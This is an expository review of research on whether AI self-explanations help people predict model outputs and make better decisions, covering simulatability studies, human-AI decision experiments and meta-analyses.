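Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations written in free text. Their test works like this:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the first model would answer each related question, or reports that the explanation doesn't settle it.
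4. The first model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's.

They compute two scores, leaving out the questions that the explanation doesn't settle:

precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (all inferences)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of the questions)

For example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. The first row below is from the study, and the other three are invented.

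| Related question | Reader infers | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | yes | no |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | yes | yes |
| Is it hard to find a bacon burger in Rabat? | yes | yes |
| Is it hard to find orange juice in Casablanca? | can't tell | no |

The precision is 2/3. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words they contain between them, ignoring words like "is" and "in". The first two questions share three of seven words, and each shares two of eight with the third. The average similarity is (0.43 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.31, so the generality is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The generality would be higher if the explanation also let people infer the model's answers to questions about, say, school lunches in Egypt.

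Neither score depends on whether the explanation is true. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly" and then answers that penguins can fly too, its explanation is false but precise. The Casablanca explanation was sensible but misled the reader about pork belly.

### How precise are the explanations?

Chen and colleagues tested explanations on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require unstated background knowledge, using online workers who had passed a qualifying exam as readers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than a justification written afterwards. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people prefer, precision was between 85% and 93%, but GPT-4 replaced the human readers.

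The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), although different people's ratings did correlate with each other (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

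A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped, because no group made predictions without them. Readers could also skip the hard questions. On StrategyQA, they judged that the explanation settled only about 59% of the related questions.

### Predicting GPT-4 with and without its explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. Each saw StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They then predicted the same answers again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had to guess every time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

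Hong and Roth suspected the results would depend on how the follow-up questions were made. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of questions. The other four sets used "pragmatic perturbations", controlled edits inspired by the philosopher Grice's rules for cooperative conversation (be informative, truthful, relevant and clear). The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer, with 100 questions of each type.

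| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed premise | a king of France becomes a president | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | the possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
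| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 14 extra correct predictions in 700, which chance could easily produce. The gains for single types are even less certain. Everyone also saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently improve predictions by both people and model judges, but the human results are too weak to support that. A real gain of a few points is still possible. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

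Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, took a similar test as simulated users. With explanations, their scores rose by roughly 30 and 15 percentage points. Unlike the people, they could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as wrong. In one condition, GPT-4.1's overall score rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If each declined question had counted as half right, as expected from a coin flip, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

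The simulated users were also poor substitutes for these participants. Model and human predictions agreed on 60.1% of questions without explanations and 59.1% with them, where chance agreement would be 50%. The stronger model did no better, averaging about 57% agreement with people across the question types. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other, but those readers followed strict rules about what an explanation implied, and people who are guessing may be harder to imitate.

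### When explanations help and when they distract

Hong and Roth also asked participants to explain each prediction. GPT-4's explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A participant used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school.

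Other explanations were accurate enough but didn't address what had changed in the follow-up question. One was about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4's answer would change. Another was about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no" because Oscars have a different shape and weight, serve a different purpose and would get damaged. In the follow-up, the Oscars had the right size, shape and weight. A reader would need to know which reason was decisive, but GPT-4 hadn't ranked them.

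Some explanations led people away from the correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. This persuaded a participant that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

When a follow-up barely differed from the original question, people often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. They were usually right, so the explanation could do little to improve their predictions.

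### Longer answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into separate points. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event and quotations, a reader would expect both in its summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of these expected points that appear in the model's new output.

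When student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's outputs, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases, with a generality of 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for news. A larger comparison of three models, which used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the annotators, showed a similar gap.

The annotators looked for points in finished texts and didn't predict anything. The experiment also had no comparison without explanations, and most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway. The experiment therefore shows how closely the model followed its explanations, but not how much a reader learned from them.

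Low precision in medicine isn't always a fault, either. A person with chest pain during exercise should get different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement. To help readers predict this, an explanation would have to include the further facts that would change the advice.

### Larger gains when language models are the readers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest benefit from explanations. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a typical question, a model read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language models, rather than people, then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two features.

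Self-explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also report the share of errors that the explanations removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, of the errors. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 36.5%. No explanation could have removed all the errors, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed only 78%.

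The follow-up cases came from real datasets in an attempt to fix a weakness in Chen and colleagues' questions, which could depend on information missing from the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

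Mayne and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which model wrote the explanation, by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. Across all five families, the replacements gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible account of how such cases are usually judged, which another model can write equally well. Self-explanations still had a small advantage in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

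Some explanations also fail badly, despite the average gain. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

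It's unclear how much of the average gain would carry over to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that simulated users can often solve the task themselves without using the explanation, although here the explanations clearly changed their predictions. A person who knows little about heart disease might learn more from an explanation of the risk factors than a language model does, and a cardiologist might learn less.

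### Do people understand a model's written reasoning?

The team that ran the January experiment did a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). It suggests that step-by-step reasoning is the most useful kind of self-explanation, at least when a language model makes the predictions. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

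| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The passage's most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | about 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Fluent wording didn't help here, and the plain template that quoted a sentence did much better. As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, much of the useful information wasn't specific to the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. The reasoning may have helped partly by showing what the passage did and didn't contain. That would also explain why it had no clear advantage on StrategyQA, which has no passage.

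People may find such reasoning harder to use than GPT-5 mini did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then chose, from four sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

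One example was a school problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." This sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although readers might expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres.

This result is a good reason not to read the text as a record of the computation. It is weaker evidence about whether people can predict a model's answers, because removing a sentence may change only the order in which the model works through a problem. In the January experiment, where some of the explanations were also step-by-step reasoning, people had to predict GPT-4's answers, and their predictions improved little or not at all.

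## Do explanations improve people's decisions, or only their confidence?

Explanations often make people more confident in an AI model and more willing to agree with it. They improve decisions less often, and they made no detectable difference in the largest comparison of experiments from before 2025. There are exceptions, including one in manufacturing, and newer results for generative AI are more encouraging.

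### Four different effects

Suppose a ranger has a camera that labels animals as wolves or huskies and gives an explanation with each label. The explanations could have four effects:

1. The ranger feels that the camera makes sense.
2. The ranger can predict which label the next animal will get.
3. The ranger follows the label when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance.
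4. The ranger makes better decisions about which animals to chase away.

Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. In the invented example below, the camera labels 80 of 100 animals correctly, and the ranger accepts or rejects each label.

| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Agreement with camera | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
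| Without explanations | 72 | 8 | 80% | 84% |
| With explanations | 78 | 14 | 92% | 84% |

With explanations, the ranger accepts six more correct labels but also six more wrong ones, so the decisions are no better overall. In a survey, the ranger might still report trusting the camera more.

More generally, suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases. If explanations raise people's acceptance of right answers by r and of wrong answers by w, then accuracy in a two-way choice changes by

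a·r − (1 − a)·w

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.

An explanation can also improve decisions without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right 87% of the time, and the explanation makes people accept both its right and its wrong answers 10 percentage points more often. Accuracy rises by 7.4 points, because people gain 8.7 points from accepting more right answers and lose 1.3 from accepting more wrong ones. Persuading people to trust the AI more would do the same. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers therefore need to report separately what people did when the AI was wrong.

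### Feeling able to predict a system

In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations generally made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on how much they understood when tested. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-question scale for how predictable a system feels and compares people's ratings with how well they could predict a system.

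Their 200 participants studied 20 sentences that a simple program had classified as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program made odd mistakes, such as calling "Wasn't good..." positive. Some participants saw a heatmap over the words, some saw a bar chart of the same numbers, and others saw no explanation. Two other groups, also without explanations, saw versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores. Everyone then predicted the output for new sentences.

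People rated the program as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on how many outputs they predicted correctly. Noise made people's predictions worse without lowering their predictability ratings. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05. After accounting for other factors, higher ratings were associated with somewhat better predictions, and greater trust in the program was associated with worse ones. With only 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

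Schuff and colleagues suggest that the participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to think you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Anyone can see that "I love the food at this place!" is positive, and that may have made people feel they knew how the program worked. When the researchers used a made-up classifier of shapes, which nobody had prior knowledge of, people's ratings did reflect how predictable it was. This result fits the idea but doesn't test it directly. A direct test could have asked people to explain the program and then rate it again.

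### A prediction test and a decision test

Testing people's predictions avoids relying on their feelings, but it can still mislead us about which explanation helps them decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed this with two experiments on the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognized.

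In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% of them preferred the explanation that showed similar meals.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Those without the AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw its recommendations 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%, so the explanations seemed to help. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time if the explanations showed similar meals, but only 48% if they listed ingredients. Yet this time 63% of people preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted them more.

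The prediction test therefore missed a difference that mattered for decisions, and people in the decision test preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues think this is due to mental effort, since people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do but can judge a meal without reading them. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

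The six-point gain from explanations is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the analysis appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent. If correlations between each person's answers increased the necessary sample size by just 33%, the gain would no longer be significant. However, Buçinca and colleagues report the same main results after repeating both experiments. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI alone.

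### When people are as good as the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that most earlier studies had used an AI that was much better than the participants at the task. In one study, the task was to classify hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive. People alone were 51.1% accurate and the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Together they reached 74.6%, which was less accurate than using the AI alone.

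In such a task, nearly anything that makes people follow the AI will look helpful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment on deceptive reviews and found that heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 points and similar examples raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore have come from the presence of highlights rather than from which words were highlighted.

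Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. In the baseline condition, people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, either highlighted words or, for the law questions, short written arguments. Each condition had about 100 people.

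For beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended label reached 88%. On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the review tasks, and their confidence intervals excluded gains of more than about two percentage points for every type of explanation, so the study was probably not just too small to detect a useful benefit.

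Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the ranger example. Book reviews were an exception, because highlights for the AI's chosen label raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone found most of those cases easy, so people using the AI may have noticed its obvious errors and relied on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which added evidence for the runner-up answer when the AI's confidence was low. It made people agree less with doubtful recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer after rejecting one, and their decisions didn't significantly improve.

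Participants didn't seem to notice that explanations weren't helping. For beer reviews, 70% found the AI's assistance useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence. For the law questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives averages for people working with AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

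| | Number of results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| AI with explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

AI clearly helped people, but adding explanations made almost no difference to how much it helped. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, which could hide a real benefit if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks.

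Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the included studies used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. For bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. For fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

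Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since updated their analysis to cover only generative AI. As of October 2026, they had combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, the improvement over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

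Perhaps explanations have become more useful. A language model's explanation often contains facts or reasoning about the task, which people can check and use, while a heatmap only marks parts of the input. But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also don't report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, so some of the extra improvement could have come from people agreeing more with a strong AI.

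The type of explanation may matter less than whether there is one. Schuff and colleagues cite another recent meta-analysis, by Haag, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in their effect on decisions.

### Professionals at work

A benefit could be easier to find among professionals, who know their tasks better than online volunteers do. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a test with fraud analysts, run with the financial company Feedzai. The analysts decided whether to approve or decline real online purchases from the company's records, and the researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent. Some analysts saw only a model's risk score, and others also saw explanations from one of three popular methods: LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The study was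 difficult to run because the analysts took part on top of their normal work, and studies of professionals are often too small to detect modest benefits.

Chen and Talwalkar's group also studied how conference organizers match papers to reviewers. In a simplified version, participants matched a summary to the right document among several candidates. Most participants who saw highlights from existing explanation methods found them helpful but made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The researchers then designed highlights for this task that marked similar passages in the two documents. These led to better decisions than either the scores alone or the existing methods. The new highlights didn't explain the model,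 so people who want help with a decision may sometimes benefit more from information about the task than about the model.

The clearest success with professionals comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). It compared experts who saw only an AI's predictions with experts who also saw heatmaps explaining them, on real work tasks. In manufacturing, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps. If the heatmaps marked where the AI had found a possible defect, workers could look there and judge for themselves. A fraud analyst who learns that the purchase amount raised a risk score cannot check in a similar way whether the purchase was fraudulent.

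### Why predicting a model isn't enough

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a general reason why people can learn to predict a model without making better decisions. They distinguish three things that someone might understand:

- f(x), the correct answer for an input x
- g(x), the model's output for x
- z(x), which is 1 if the model is wrong about x and 0 if it is right

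A simulation test measures how well people know the model's answer, g. To make good decisions, they need to know the right answer, f, or else both g and whether the model is wrong, z. In a two-way choice, anyone who knows g and z can work out f.

Most explanation methods compute an explanation from the input and the model, without using the correct answer. For example, a camera might label an animal "wolf", with an explanation that highlights the snow around it. If the same photograph could show either a wolf or a husky, the label and explanation would be the same in both cases. A reader who knows nothing about wolves or huskies would then give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. They may learn how the camera works from the explanation, but they can't use it to work out when the camera is wrong.

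A reader who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf can do better by noticing that the snow is highlighted, disregarding the label and looking at the animal. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* calls such knowledge task-specific intuition. Its central result is that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, explanations can improve their understanding of the model's outputs but not of the correct answers or the model's errors.

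The analysis behind this result assumes that the person's understanding stays fixed, but people who later find out the right answers can learn when a model tends to fail. It also assumes that the model has no further information that could improve its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmap, which marked punctuation whenever the model was wrong, would violate that assumption.

In the paper's experiments, people agreed with the AI more often when the explanation fitted their intuitions, and also when the researchers designed the task to leave them no intuitions to use. An explanation that fits a mistaken intuition could therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The researchers say these experiments support their theory but don't directly confirm the proofs.

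### Finding faults that nobody has mentioned

People who look for faults in a model also need this kind of knowledge, because they have to recognize a problem when an explanation shows one. This is easier if someone has told them what to look for. For example, Sixt and colleagues' participants judged five named attributes of the imaginary animals. Ribeiro and colleagues' students had to think of the snow themselves, but snow is easy to see.

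Adebayo and three co-authors reached a discouraging conclusion in their 2022 paper *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, which Chen and Talwalkar cite. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer, like the snow behind the wolves.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study also had to find errors without being warned about them, but in single outputs rather than in the model as a whole. In one case, the AI had supposedly mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. People who saw photographs of sweet potato fries could compare them with the meal and notice the mistake. When the AI was wrong, people who saw ingredient lists instead did no better than guessing.

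Guo and colleagues tested explanations based on the internal features of a language classifier. They trained one classifier on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. They then told a language model which fault to look for and asked it to judge, from an input and its most important features, whether the classifier had learned from toxic comments. Seeing one or two features didn't improve its accuracy, while seeing three, four or five raised it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. An ideal reader could have got nearly all the useful information from the first three. We can infer little from this test about whether human auditors would find a fault that nobody had mentioned.

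### Measuring an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves a particular decision. Researchers must first specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, how likely those facts are, and a score for each outcome. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5.

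They then calculate two scores for an ideal decision-maker. R₀ is the best score possible without looking at individual cases, for example by never doing a biopsy. R is the best score possible using everything known about each case. The difference, R − R₀, is the most anyone could gain from using the details of each case. In a collection of chest X-rays, it was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of R₀.

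The explanation itself adds nothing to the ideal decision-maker's score. It is computed from the input and the model's output, and an ideal decision-maker has already used everything in them. Explanations can only help because real people miss things. The value of an explanation to real people is

(average score with the explanation) − (average score without it)

Measuring this requires an experiment with people, but the ideal scores help interpret the result. Suppose 70 of 100 animals are huskies. A ranger who always says "husky" is right 70% of the time, and an ideal reader of the photographs is right 95% of the time. If rangers with the camera but no explanations get 94%, even an excellent explanation can add only one point, and we would learn almost nothing about its quality from the experiment. If they get 80% without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations added 6 of a possible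 15 points.

Researchers could use this to avoid running studies on tasks where explanations have little chance of helping. Guo and colleagues argue that Bansal and colleagues' review tasks were of this kind, because most of the explanations added little useful information beyond what people's own judgments already included. But they already knew the results when they made this argument. Predicting the outcome of a new study would be a better test.

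The method has other limits. The ideal score is hard to estimate for images or text, because a program can memorize the cases and seem perfect. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this, but the estimate then depends on the grouping. Doctors may also notice things about a patient that aren't in the data, which would make the true maximum higher than the estimate. R − R₀ is also the same for every explanation of the same task, so it can't show which explanation people will use well.

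The method also needs a score that captures what matters, which isn't always possible. One reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the proposal, imagines an AI adviser that correctly tells a student she will probably regret majoring in physics and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol anyway out of indignation, and a measure based on regret would count the explanation as harmful. Another reader points out that radiologists are responsible for their decisions, so they may want an explanation they can review even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Jessica Hullman, who wrote the post and co-wrote the proposal, agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly.
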